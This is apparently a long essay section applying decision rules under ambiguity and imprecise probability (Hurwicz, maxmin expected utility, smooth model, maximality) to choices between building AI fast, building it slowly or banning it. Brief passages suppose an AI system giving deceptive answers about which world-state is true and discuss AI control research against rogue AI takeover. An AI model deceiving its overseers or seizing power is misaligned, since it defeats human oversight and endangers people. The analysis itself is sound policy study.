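Someone who wants to defend building slowly should give up the condition about duplicate states. Her case is that building slowly succeeds in more of the possible states of the world, and the condition prevents the number of states from counting. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) provides a stronger reason by proving that the condition conflicts with ordinary dominance once the other assumptions are in place. The argument above made (80, 80, 0) and (80, 0, 0) equally good, yet the first dominates the second. The Hurwicz criterion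 also gives them the same score, so it can fail to rank a dominating option above the one it dominates. Few people would give up dominance to keep the condition about duplicate states.

Another option is to drop the assumption that indifference is transitive, so that A can be as good as B, and B as good as C, without A being as good as C. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, concluded that indifference is necessarily intransitive under rules for complete ignorance. Dropping transitivity preserves the duplicates condition but does not capture the idea that succeeding in more states is better.

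Rejecting the condition means giving up what Maskin considers the best expression of complete ignorance, and the decision maker then has to say how finely to divide the states. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, though he concedes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, objects that there are many more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black. Someone who had seen a thousand black ravens and gave each possibility equal weight would bet that the next one was some other colour. A sensible division has to reflect the evidence, which again requires a judgement about likelihood. The defender of building slowly should probably admit to making such a judgement, and say that "safe only if built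 slowly" is too plausible to ignore.

Pettigrew also looks for a rule that takes middle payoffs into account. In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), he orders each option's payoffs from worst to best and gives each rank its own weight. With weights of 0.5 for the worst payoff, 0.2 for the middle one and 0.3 for the best, building slowly scores 40 and the other two options score 30. If every weight is above 0, the rule also respects dominance.

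His conditions for this rule are too strong, however. One of them requires that adding equally good options to equally good options gives equally good totals. Since (50, 0) ties with (0, 50), adding (50, 0) to each makes (100, 0) tie with (50, 50). That is true only if the best and worst payoffs have the same weight, which is the principle of insufficient reason again. The generalised rule can still be used without this justification, but the decision maker then has to defend several weights instead of one.

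### Where the weight could come from

The optimism weight might simply describe a person's temperament. That is enough for an investor risking her own money, but a public official needs a better basis for the weight, because two officials with the same evidence and payoffs would choose opposite AI policies if one had a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.4, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

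A legislature could instead fix a weight by convention, as governments fix a discount rate for public investment. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) describes a central planner whose preferences include a similar weight, applied to a set of probabilities. A convention would at least make decisions consistent. With a weight of 0.2, the government would permit Sunstein's $2 billion technology and ban AI in the worked table. But the weight would have to be settled before anyone knew which policies it favoured, since an official who knew that the decision changed at 0.3 could propose 0.29 or 0.31 to get the result they wanted.

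A third possibility is that the weight is really a probability. The payoff scale suggests this reading, since it equates a ban with a 30% chance of the best future, and the decision maker is indifferent between a ban and building fast when the weight is 0.3. Thierry Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a proposal by Thomas Strat, who interpreted the weight on the worst case as the decision maker's own probability that the ambiguity will be resolved unfavourably.

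The optimism weight α cannot be the probability of any state. Three bets that each pay 100 in a different column of the worked table and 0 in the others would each score 100α, as if each state had a probability of α. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so α would have to be one third. A fourth bet that pays 100 in two of the columns and 0 in the third should then be worth 66.7, but it also scores 100α, which is 33.3.

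Strat's reading avoids the contradiction only if "unfavourably" means unfavourably for whichever option she chooses. A weight of 0.6 would then mean a 60% chance of good luck whether she bets that AI is safe or that it is not. That is a belief about her luck and gives a legislator no information about AI.

Schwarz thinks that people can always assign probabilities, at least vague ones, and that every rule that does without them is terrible. In his example, someone finds a plastic bag in a park and offers a companion a million pounds unless it contains a red tetrahedron with certain green letters on it, in which case the companion owes a penny. Under maximin, she should reject the offer. The Hurwicz criterion does better, since she should accept under any optimism weight above one in a hundred million. But if the bet were reversed, so that she would win a million pounds only if the tetrahedron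 were there and lose £10,000 otherwise, she should still accept under an optimism weight of 2%. The weight that gives sensible advice therefore depends on how likely the tetrahedron is.

### Maximax and miracles

Sunstein defends maximax in limited circumstances, though it looks reckless as a general rule. He argues that if two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, regulators should choose that one. This might apply to an AI system that searches for new antibiotics under laboratory supervision. If the worst outcome is a wasted research budget, much as it is with an ordinary search, the chance of a new class of drugs is a good reason to try the system.

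Neither comparison with building fast fits these circumstances. Building fast has a much worse downside than a ban. It has the same downside as building slowly, but its upside is only 100 against 80, and building slowly also avoids extinction in the middle column.

Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst case may eliminate "miracles", extraordinary benefits whose probability is as uncertain as that of the disaster. For AI these might include cures for most major diseases. A regulator who counts possible extinction without a probability, but ignores possible cures because they have none, needs a reason for treating them differently. The Hurwicz criterion is the simplest rule that counts both outcomes.

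One good reason is that a later government could lift a ban, so the miracles need not be lost forever. Another is that a ban limited to superintelligence, like Miotti's, would give up only the miracles that require it.

### Different optimism or different probabilities

In everyday speech, an optimist about AI thinks that a good outcome is likely, but a person can have a high optimism weight without any view about what is likely. Supporters and opponents of fast development could therefore disagree about how likely the outcomes are, how much optimism weight to use, or what payoffs to assign.

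Most of their public statements, including Trump's and MIRI's, are about probabilities. Druzin and colleagues place AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and they complain that opponents of regulation use this dispute to ignore calls for action. Some objections are about payoffs. For example, Druzin and colleagues quote a warning that SB 1047 would discourage innovation in California.

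An appendix to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could follow if governments decided wrongly about a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing the treaty would lead to human extinction, while wrongly halting would give up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and could leave a country behind others that did not comply. Two governments could accept this list, have no idea which error was more likely, and still choose differently because one was more optimistic and gave more weight to the best case.

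Bets could help distinguish the explanations. An experimenter could offer someone one prize worth 100 if AI is safe by default and another worth 100 if it is not. If she has probabilities, her values for the two prizes add up to 100, such as 30 and 70. If she uses the Hurwicz criterion with a weight of 0.2, she values each at 20, for a total of 40, and with a weight of 0.8 the total is 160. With a weight of exactly 0.5 the total is 100, the same as with probabilities, but three prizes, one for each state in the worked table, would reveal the difference because her values would add up to 150. Economists have developed experiments with a similar purpose, including those in *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019).

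Nobody could collect a prize after extinction, so a real experiment would have to use nearer events, such as whether a new model passes a safety test. People's attitudes to those events might not match their attitudes to the survival of humanity.

Their other opinions provide weaker evidence. Someone who supports fast AI because she generally gives weight to the best case should also be relaxed about other technologies with unknown dangers. If she is cautious about those, her support for fast AI more likely comes from her beliefs about AI. Her response to new research would also be informative. Evidence that "unsafe however built" was less likely than she had thought should change the view of someone who relies on probabilities, but not that of a strict follower of the Hurwicz criterion, unless it ruled the state out altogether.

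## Ambiguity aversion and expected utility over a range of probabilities

Under maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion, new evidence about AI changes the choice only if it rules out a state. A legislator who cannot settle on a single probability may still know more than these rules can use. She may be confident, for example, that the chance of "unsafe however built" is between 10% and 70%. Each option then has a range of expected payoffs, and she needs a rule for comparing ranges. Many such rules express *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones.

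### Ellsberg's urns

The simpler of the two thought experiments in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) uses two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red acts as if fewer than half the balls in the second urn were red. If she also prefers it when betting on black, she acts as if fewer than half were black, and these can't both be true.

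The second experiment uses one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The table shows what each of four bets pays in dollars.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Most people prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. The pattern violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a state where two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so only the payoffs on red and black should matter, and the second pair has the same red and black payoffs as the first. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion cannot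 explain the pattern either, because every bet has a best payoff of 100 and a worst payoff of 0.

People seem to be responding to how much they know about the chances. The chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of black or yellow is exactly two thirds, while the other two bets have unknown chances. Ellsberg was interested in people who kept these preferences after thinking them over, and he tried the questions on leading theorists. Paul Samuelson's answers satisfied the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Savage violated his own axioms and stood by his answers.

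Real problems rarely have the symmetry that might justify giving each colour in an urn the same probability, as Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) argue in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*. They describe a 70-year-old smoker who enters the same medical details into five online calculators and learns that his chance of heart disease within ten years is 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% or 50%. He knows too much to treat illness and health as equally likely, but not enough to settle on one figure. A legislator comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe is in a similar position, except that the forecasts, unlike the calculators, are not based on thousands of past cases.

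### The lowest expected payoff

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known rule for this situation, *maxmin expected utility*. The decision maker starts with a set C of probability assignments, calculates each option's expected payoff under every assignment in C, and scores the option by the lowest result:

value of c = the minimum, over all P in C, of the sum over states of P(s) × w(c, s).

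The rule is the same as ordinary expected value if C contains one assignment, and the same as maximin if C contains every possible assignment. For Ellsberg's second urn, the rule gives the four bets values of 33.3, 0, 33.3 and 66.7, which reproduces the usual choices.

To apply it to the worked table, suppose that the chance of "unsafe however built" lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and that the other two states split the remaining probability equally. These figures are invented, like the payoffs. The last column gives the largest regret, which is used by a rule discussed below.

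| Option | Expected payoff at 0.1 | Expected payoff at 0.7 | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 45 | 15 | 15 | 27 |
| Build slowly | 72 | 24 | 24 | **6** |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | **30** | 42 |

Maxmin expected utility favours a ban, as maximin did, but evidence can change its recommendation. If research lowered the upper limit below 0.625, building slowly would have an expected utility above 30 at every point in the range and would become the recommended policy. Evidence about the lower limit has no effect, so the rule would still favour a ban if we learned that the chance might be as low as 1%.

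The choice of which estimates to include in the set therefore determines the policy. If the legislator includes every estimate that an informed person has defended, the most alarmed forecaster's estimate becomes the upper limit and decides the policy. The legislator needs a reason to exclude that estimate, and the more her reason resembles a judgement about who is probably right, the closer she comes to having probabilities after all.

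The rule has a mathematical foundation similar to Savage's. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace his condition on shared payoffs with two weaker ones. First, mixing two options in the same proportion with a certain payoff should not reverse the preference between them. Second, if two options are equally good, tossing a coin to decide between them is at least as good as either. The second condition explains the appeal of hedging. Bets on red and on black from the unknown urn are both ambiguous, but choosing the colour by a fair coin toss gives exactly a 50% chance of winning. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets these conditions and a few ordinary ones behaves as if she were maximising her lowest expected payoff over some set of probabilities.

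### When the range settles the matter

A decision maker can sometimes choose without any attitude to ambiguity. Sunstein recommends *breakeven analysis*, finding the point at which two options are equally good and checking whether the whole range lies on one side of it. His $100 million regulation passes this test, and so do certain uses of AI if they cost society $500 million and bring at least $600 million in benefits.

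In the worked table, the expected value of building slowly is 80 times the chance that the true state is not "unsafe however built", so the chance at which building slowly and a ban are equally good depends on the value of a ban.

| Payoff of a ban | Chance of "unsafe however built" below which building slowly is better |
|---|---|
| 30 | 62.5% |
| 50 | 37.5% |
| 70 | 12.5% |
| 76 | 5% |

Suppose a legislator accepted a range from 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, to 10%, the higher of the AI researchers' two medians. Building slowly would have the higher expected utility across the whole range if she valued a ban below 72, and the ban would if she valued it above 79.7. She would need a further rule only if her value fell between those figures. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters were estimating extinction from AI as people are likely to build it, and a careful developer might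 face a lower risk. She would also have to disregard the many researchers who gave figures above 10%.

Breakeven analysis gives no answer when the range crosses the threshold, as 0.1 to 0.7 does, or when there is no range at all.

### Weighting the best case and measuring regret

Maxmin expected utility counts only the most pessimistic end of the range. A weighted form, often called *alpha-maxmin*, also counts the most optimistic end:

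value of c = α × (highest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff).

The α-maxmin rule applies the Hurwicz formula to expected payoffs instead of payoffs. Hurwicz proposed a version of it in 1951. *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) identifies conditions on preferences under which someone behaves this way.

With an optimism weight of α, building slowly scores 24 + 48α, building fast 15 + 30α, and a ban 30. Building slowly therefore beats the ban when α exceeds 0.125, and it beats building fast at every α. It could never rank first under the original Hurwicz criterion, which leaves out the middle column. Here the middle column has a probability, so a high payoff there raises the expected payoff.

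Ellsberg's own rule in the 1961 article used a best guess instead of the best case. The decision maker weights an option's expected payoff under her best estimate by her confidence in that estimate, and gives the remaining weight to its lowest expected payoff. If her best estimate of the chance of "unsafe however built" is 0.4, building slowly is worth 48 on that estimate and 24 at worst, so she should choose it if her confidence exceeds 25%. A confidence weight is easier to defend in public than an optimism weight, since an official can cite the quality of the evidence as a reason for more or less confidence.

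Minimax regret can also be applied to a range of probabilities. At each probability in the range, an option's regret is the best expected payoff available minus the option's own expected payoff. The decision maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 27 for building fast, 6 for building slowly and 42 for a ban, so she builds slowly. Building slowly has its largest regret when the chance is 0.7, where the ban is the best option, and the ban has its largest regret when the chance is 0.1. Raising the upper limit of the range to 0.9 would not change her choice.

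When the choice is between building slowly and a ban, each of these rules in effect compares one probability from the range with 0.625. Maxmin expected utility uses the top of the range, 0.7, and minimax regret uses the midpoint, 0.4. The weighted form uses a point that moves down from the top as the optimism weight rises. So in this example an ambiguity-averse legislator votes as someone with a single, more pessimistic probability would. She differs from that person only when she faces other bets. If she were offered a prize that pays out if AI is unsafe however people build it, she would value the prize as if the chance were 0.1, the bottom of the range.

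### The smooth model

Another drawback of maxmin expected utility is that the set C reflects both what a decision-maker believes and how much it dislikes ambiguity, which makes disagreements hard to interpret. If two ministries read the same evidence, one might use a probability range of 0.1 to 0.7 and recommend a ban, while the other uses 0.1 to 0.6 and recommends building slowly. Nobody can tell from their choices whether the second ministry thinks it knows more or only dislikes ambiguity less.

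Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two:

value of c = the sum, over all P, of μ(P) × φ(expected payoff of c under P).

Here μ(P) is the weight the decision maker gives to P being the right assignment, and the function φ expresses her attitude to not knowing which assignment is right. If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters, as it did when Sunstein's regulators assigned probabilities to probabilities. If φ flattens as payoffs rise, a loss in expected payoff hurts more than an equal gain helps, and she is ambiguity averse. Klibanoff and colleagues single out the exponential form φ(x) = −(1/a) × e^(−ax), in which the degree of ambiguity aversion is constant and measured by a.

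Suppose the legislator gives equal weight to a chance of 0.1 and a chance of 0.7. Building slowly then has an expected payoff of 72 or 24. The next table gives the certain payoff she would consider as good as building slowly.

| Coefficient a | Value of building slowly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 45.1 |
| 0.05 | 36.1 |
| 0.115 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 25.4 |

She switches to the ban at a coefficient of about 0.115. This number is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the payoff scale, but it describes someone who would accept a guaranteed 45 in place of an option worth either 40 or 60. As the coefficient grows, the value approaches 24, the lowest expected payoff, so maxmin expected utility is the limiting case of unlimited aversion.

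This separation requires the decision maker to have the weights μ. If she can say that 0.1 and 0.7 are equally credible, a follower of Savage will tell her that her probability is 0.4 and that she should build slowly. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that a guess about which expert is best informed is less firmly grounded than the odds of a lottery, even when both probabilities are 20%, so she may reasonably treat the guess with more caution. This describes well how people feel about such guesses, but it doesn't explain where the weights should come from when experts disagree about something that has never happened.

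*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the smooth model a new foundation for the special case where the decision maker believes that data could in principle reveal the true probabilities. Someone drawing repeatedly from an urn, replacing the ball each time, is in that position and could use the draws to correct her weights. A government cannot build superintelligence many times and count the failures, so equal weights on 0.1 and 0.7 are open to the same objection as equal probabilities for the states.

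### Charity and AI models

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers, have used the weighted form to ask whether ambiguity aversion favours work on existential risk. Suppose a flourishing long-run future is worth 100 and helping people now is worth 1. Suppose also that work on existential risk would certainly prevent a catastrophe, but that there may be no catastrophe to prevent. That work guarantees 100, while helping people now yields 101 if no catastrophe was coming and 1 if one was. An ambiguity-averse donor should therefore fund the work on existential risk.

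The result can reverse if a catastrophe is certain without the work but the work may fail. The work then yields either 100 or 0, while helping people now yields 1 for certain. A donor who looks only at the lowest expected payoff will help people now if the lowest credible chance that the work succeeds is under 1%. That is easily true of one person's gift, but less plausible for a large government programme.

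Ambiguity aversion penalises whichever option has the more uncertain result, so it does not inherently favour safety. It favours a ban in the worked table partly because the table gives the ban a value of 30 in every state, although a world without advanced AI might be ambiguous too.

*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) uses real data to study a smaller AI decision, which language model should answer a user's query. In the paper's framework, an analyst gives a decision maker a recommended action and a *certificate*, an upper limit on the action's loss that holds with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Her alternative is a safe default with a known loss C, where losses run from 0 to 1. If she follows the recommendation only when the certificate is no higher than C, her expected loss cannot exceed C + 0.05 × (1 − C), even if she knows little about the process that generated the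 data. In the language model application, the best guarantee sometimes came from a model whose estimated payoff was lower but more precise.

The ban in the worked table resembles their safe default. Its payoff of 30 out of 100 is a loss of 0.7, so a legislator who followed this procedure could expect a loss of at most 0.715, or a payoff of at least 28.5. To certify building slowly, an analyst would have to show with 95% confidence that the chance of "unsafe however built" was at most 62.5%. Regulators would then have a clear standard of evidence, but meeting it takes data. Developers can test a language model on thousands of queries, whereas nobody has comparable trials of systems far more capable than humans.

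### When information arrives

Ambiguity-averse preferences can reverse as evidence comes in. Suppose someone has chosen the bet on "black or yellow" from Ellsberg's second urn, worth 66.7 under maxmin expected utility, over "red or yellow", worth 33.3. An assistant draws the ball, announces that it is not yellow, and lets her switch. Her bet now wins only on black, and the other only on red. When she updates every probability in her set, the chance of red lies between one third and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and two thirds. She switches to red because its lowest expected payoff is 33.3, while black's is 0.

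If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid $100, so switching would have made no difference. Her policy of switching therefore gives her "red or yellow", the bet she rejected at the start. If she foresees this, she should pay up to $33 to stop the assistant from telling her anything. A person who maximises expected value with a single probability never has a reason to refuse free information of this kind, since she can always ignore it.

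The same thing can happen with evidence about AI. Suppose the chance of "unsafe however built" is known to be 50%, so that building slowly is worth 40 and a ban 30. The government can ask an AI system which state is true. The system may be honest or deceptive, so the chance that its answer is correct lies anywhere between 20% and 80%, whichever state is true. Whatever it answers, the chance that AI is unsafe then lies between 20% and 80%. The lowest expected payoff of building slowly falls to 16, so the government bans AI. It knew before asking that either answer would make it switch from building slowly to a ban. Statisticians call this widening of the range *dilation*.

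One reply is that she should make a plan at the start and keep to it. The person betting on "black or yellow" would refuse to switch, and the government would build slowly whatever the system answered. A treaty or a statute can make such a commitment credible. But keeping to the plan requires her to act against her later preference, and the rule that produced both preferences gives her no reason to trust the earlier one more.

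A second reply is to change the set of probabilities. In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that maxmin expected utility avoids reversals if the order in which information arrives is fixed in advance and the set is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of the probabilities of the news with the probabilities the decision maker could hold after it. In the urn, a rectangular set allows the chance of red to be anything from one ninth to 1. The decision maker then prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never switches, but she has discarded the one thing she knew for certain, that exactly a third of the balls are red. In the AI example, the government would have to treat a known 50% as a range of 20% to 80% before asking any question, and ban AI immediately.

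Defenders can also accept the reversals as a drawback of caution. Much of the problem comes from violating the sure-thing principle, since someone who lets the yellow column affect her choice between red and black will often choose differently once she learns that the ball is not yellow. On this view, the objection adds little to Savage's original complaint, which anyone who finds the usual urn choices reasonable has already rejected. I think this reply underrates the objection, because refusing relevant information looks like a failure to pursue one's own goals, whereas a preference between two bets may be a matter of taste.

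The objection matters for AI policy because much of the case for going slowly is that it gives people time to learn. Most evidence would help an ambiguity-averse government, since a good safety test narrows the range of probabilities. But evidence of unknown reliability, such as an AI system's account of its own intentions, can widen it. A government using maxmin expected utility would do better to work out how far it can trust such a source before consulting it.

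### Requirement, permission or error

Raiffa made the most direct argument that ambiguity aversion is an error, in the same 1961 journal issue as Ellsberg's article. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before drawing from the 90-ball urn. Under plan A, heads gives her the bet on "red" and tails the bet on "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads gives "black" and tails "red or yellow". If she has the usual preferences, she likes plan A's bet better on heads and on tails, so she should prefer plan A. But whichever ball she draws, both plans give her a 50% chance of $100, so she prefers one of two plans that are the same in every respect she cares about.

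Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem, or else that the preference for plan A is not compelling once the plans are understood. Maxmin expected utility supports the second answer. It values both plans at 50, because the coin hedges the ambiguity in plan B. A defender of the rule must give up the idea that an option which is better on heads and better on tails is better overall. That is a real drawback, though she can say that the ambiguity in plan B's two bets cancels out only when someone considers them together.

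Gilboa and Marinacci are the best source for the view that reason requires something other than a single probability. They argue that Savage's axioms may convince someone that she ought to have a probability, but do not determine which one. Other people should come to share her probability if she has good reasons for it, and without such reasons she is basing weighty decisions on an arbitrary belief. They write, "Being able to admit ignorance is not a mistake", and apply this to central bankers and to leaders deciding on military action.

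This is a strong argument for using a set of probabilities, but it does not show that she should judge each option by its lowest expected utility. A legislator can admit that the chance of disaster is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7 and then use minimax regret, the weighted form with a high optimism weight, or a rule that leaves some options unranked. The condition that favours hedging is a separate assumption in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, and ignorance of the probabilities does not commit anyone to it. Ellsberg regarded the minority who preferred the unknown urn as no less reasonable than the majority.

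Permission is therefore the most defensible verdict, though it leaves a government with the same difficulty as the Hurwicz criterion. In the worked example, the government would have to explain to a citizen that it banned AI because its optimism weight was 0.1 instead of 0.2.

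## Imprecise probabilities that leave policies unranked

Maxmin expected utility and similar rules turn a range of probabilities into a full ranking of the options by adding an attitude to ambiguity. A legislator who cannot defend any such attitude can instead accept only the conclusions that every probability in her range supports. If some probabilities favour a ban on AI and others favour building it slowly, she ranks neither policy above the other. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules of this kind, which exclude some options and permit the rest.

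### Three rules for excluding options

- **Maximality** excludes an option if some other option has a higher expected payoff under every probability assignment in the set.
- **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, permits an option only if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one assignment in the set.
- **Interval dominance** excludes an option if its highest expected payoff over the set is below another option's lowest.

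Suppose again that the chance of "unsafe however built" lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and that the other two states split the rest equally.

| Option | Expected payoff | Maximality | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 15 to 45 | Excluded | Excluded | Permitted |
| Build slowly | 24 to 72 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ban | 30 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

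Building slowly is better than building fast at every probability in the range, although the two ranges of expected payoffs overlap. Interval dominance does not rank building slowly higher because it compares the lowest expected payoff of one option with the highest of the other, even when these occur at different probabilities. Maximality compares the options at the same probability, so option a beats option b if the lowest expected value of a − b over the set of probabilities is above 0 (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024, *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*).

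All three rules exclude building fast because every assignment in the set makes "safe by default" and "safe only if built slowly" equally likely. If the set also contained an assignment that made "safe by default" more than four times as likely as "safe only if built slowly", building fast would be best under that assignment, and all three rules would permit it.

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options but can differ when there are more. Suppose the government could also let companies build a few limited systems and ban the rest, with invented payoffs of 53 in the first two states and 13 in the third. This option beats a ban by 49 to 30 when the chance of the third state is at the bottom of its range, and beats building slowly by 25 to 24 when that chance is at the top, so maximality permits it. But building slowly is better than this option at every chance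 below 0.675, and a ban is better at every chance above 0.575. It is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility excludes it.

E-admissibility seems right here if the government is willing to toss a coin. A fair coin toss between building slowly and a ban has expected payoffs of 55, 55 and 15 in the three states, two points more than the half-measure in each. A government that refuses to leave the decision to chance lacks this option, and could reasonably regard the half-measure as a compromise.

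In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) finds maximality at least as defensible as E-admissibility. He objects that E-admissibility cannot be built up from comparisons between pairs of options. For example, it permits the half-measure when the only alternative is building slowly or when the only alternative is a ban, but not when both alternatives are available. He also objects that no single probability assignment makes both of the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment better than their alternatives. That objection is weaker, because Ellsberg offered his bets in pairs, and the two rules agree when there are only two options.

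What maximality permits also depends on which options are available. If the only options were building fast and a ban, it would permit both, but adding the option of building slowly would rule out building fast. This is easier to accept than the same kind of dependence in minimax regret, because the new option is itself better than the one it removes.

### Why beliefs might be sets

The case for using a set starts from the idea that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence. Mogensen's example compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for mosquito nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. Someone who wants to do the most good should, it seems, give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

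Mogensen argues that it is not, because the indirect effects of saving a life are likely to matter far more than the direct one, and nobody can predict them. Some studies find that parents have fewer children when fewer children die, so the population does not grow, while others find that the fall in births only partly offsets the lives saved. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since more people strain the environment more but also produce more inventions. Each of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Bostrom has calculated that cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, so even a tiny change could outweigh everything else.

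Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set of probabilities contains at least one assignment under which Make-A-Wish does more good. Under maximality, someone who cares only about doing the most good then has no preference between the charities. Mogensen does not recommend giving to Make-A-Wish. He is inclined to believe the usual ranking is correct, but he knows of no decision theory that both supports it and adequately accounts for our ignorance.

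The argument's weak point is how to decide which probability assignments belong in the set. One proposal is to include every chance that the evidence leaves open, but a counterexample from the philosopher James Joyce shows that this makes the set too wide. Someone draws a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards heads, another equally biased towards tails. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, yet the probability of heads is exactly one half. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the set must be wide enough for his conclusion and appeals to intuition instead.

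### From unawareness to suspended judgment

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has taken the argument further in a series of essays that began in 2025, which he summarises in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026). He is concerned with the *impartial good*, the value of all of an action's consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. He argues that we have not thought of many of these consequences and understand the others only in broad outline, so we should suspend judgment about which actions serve the impartial good.

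His 2025 essay *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* sets out a procedure in four steps:

1. List the possibilities that people have thought of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and add a *catch-all* for everything else.
2. Divide each possibility into more specific versions, since an AI takeover could be terrible or fairly benign.
3. Give each version a value, and use a set of probability assignments instead of a single one.
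4. Calculate each strategy's expected value under every assignment, and call one strategy better only if it is ahead under all of them.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons why the resulting ranges should be wide. Specific versions leave out details that could reverse their value, however finely we divide them. The catch-all is even harder to assess, because researchers notice possibilities that interest them and that their colleagues discuss, which are not a fair sample. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds learns that her campaign might help a hostile AI win human sympathy and take power. She should probably become more pessimistic about the effects she has not thought of, but she has no obvious way to calculate how much.

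Adding a catch-all, a state nobody has described in which each option could be worth anything from 0 to 100, has a large effect on the worked table. Building fast could be worth 100 in that state and building slowly 0. If the chance of that state is above about 8.3%, some assignment in the set puts building fast ahead, and maximality permits all three options. This assumes that the decision maker cannot rule out an extreme difference between two similar policies. If she thinks the unknown effects of building slowly and building fast are much the same, building slowly still wins.

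DiGiovanni applies his procedure to research on *AI control*, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. He considers four long-lasting futures, in which rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or something else shapes what happens. The value of the research is the change it makes in the probability of each future, multiplied by that future's value and added up:

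value = Δp(rogue) × V(rogue) + Δp(benevolent) × V(benevolent) + Δp(malevolent) × V(malevolent) + Δp(other) × V(other).

He gives each quantity a range, which he describes as a wild guess. The research might lower the chance of a rogue AI future by up to two percentage points or raise it by up to one, for instance by speeding up AI progress or making companies complacent. A rogue AI future might be worth anything from 0 to 1, and a benevolent human one anything from 0.2 to 2. He then picks three pairs of estimates from these ranges.

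| What changes between the two estimates | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a benevolent human future falls from 2 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research raises the chance of rogue AI by half a point instead of lowering it by half a point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The research raises the chance of a benevolent human future by 0.04 points instead of 0.2 | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

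In the first pair, the research has its intended effect, but people might be wrong about how good the resulting future is. In the others, the research might not have its intended effect. If it makes one future less likely, it must make another more likely. In the second pair, the chance of "something else" falls by two points instead of one, and in the third it rises by 0.16 points instead of staying the same. Since DiGiovanni sees no way to weigh these estimates against each other without making up the weights, he declines to say whether the research is better than doing nothing.

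The sign of the result can change within his ranges, but the example does not show that a careful person must accept those ranges. In the first pair, rogue AI is worth 0.7, near the top of its range, and the research has positive value only if a benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much. Someone who thinks a future run by rogue AI would be close to worthless would put V(rogue) near 0, and the research would then have positive value in both rows of that pair. The second pair does not depend on such a judgment. It rests on the familiar worry that safety research might speed up dangerous AI, and more evidence about what such research has done so far could narrow the range.

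### A pause with a 45% to 65% chance of helping

In his essays, DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development. *A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition about his argument, discusses an official whose probability that a pause would lower existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. She can support a pause, oppose it or do nothing.

If a helpful pause would do as much good as a harmful one would do damage, supporting it has an expected value of 2p − 1, where p is the chance that it helps. For p between 0.45 and 0.65, that value is between −0.1 and 0.3. Opposing the pause has an expected value of 1 − 2p, and doing nothing has an expected value of 0. No option beats another at every p in the range, so maximality permits all three. If the lowest p were 0.51, supporting the pause would have an expected value of at least 0.02, and maximality would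 require it.

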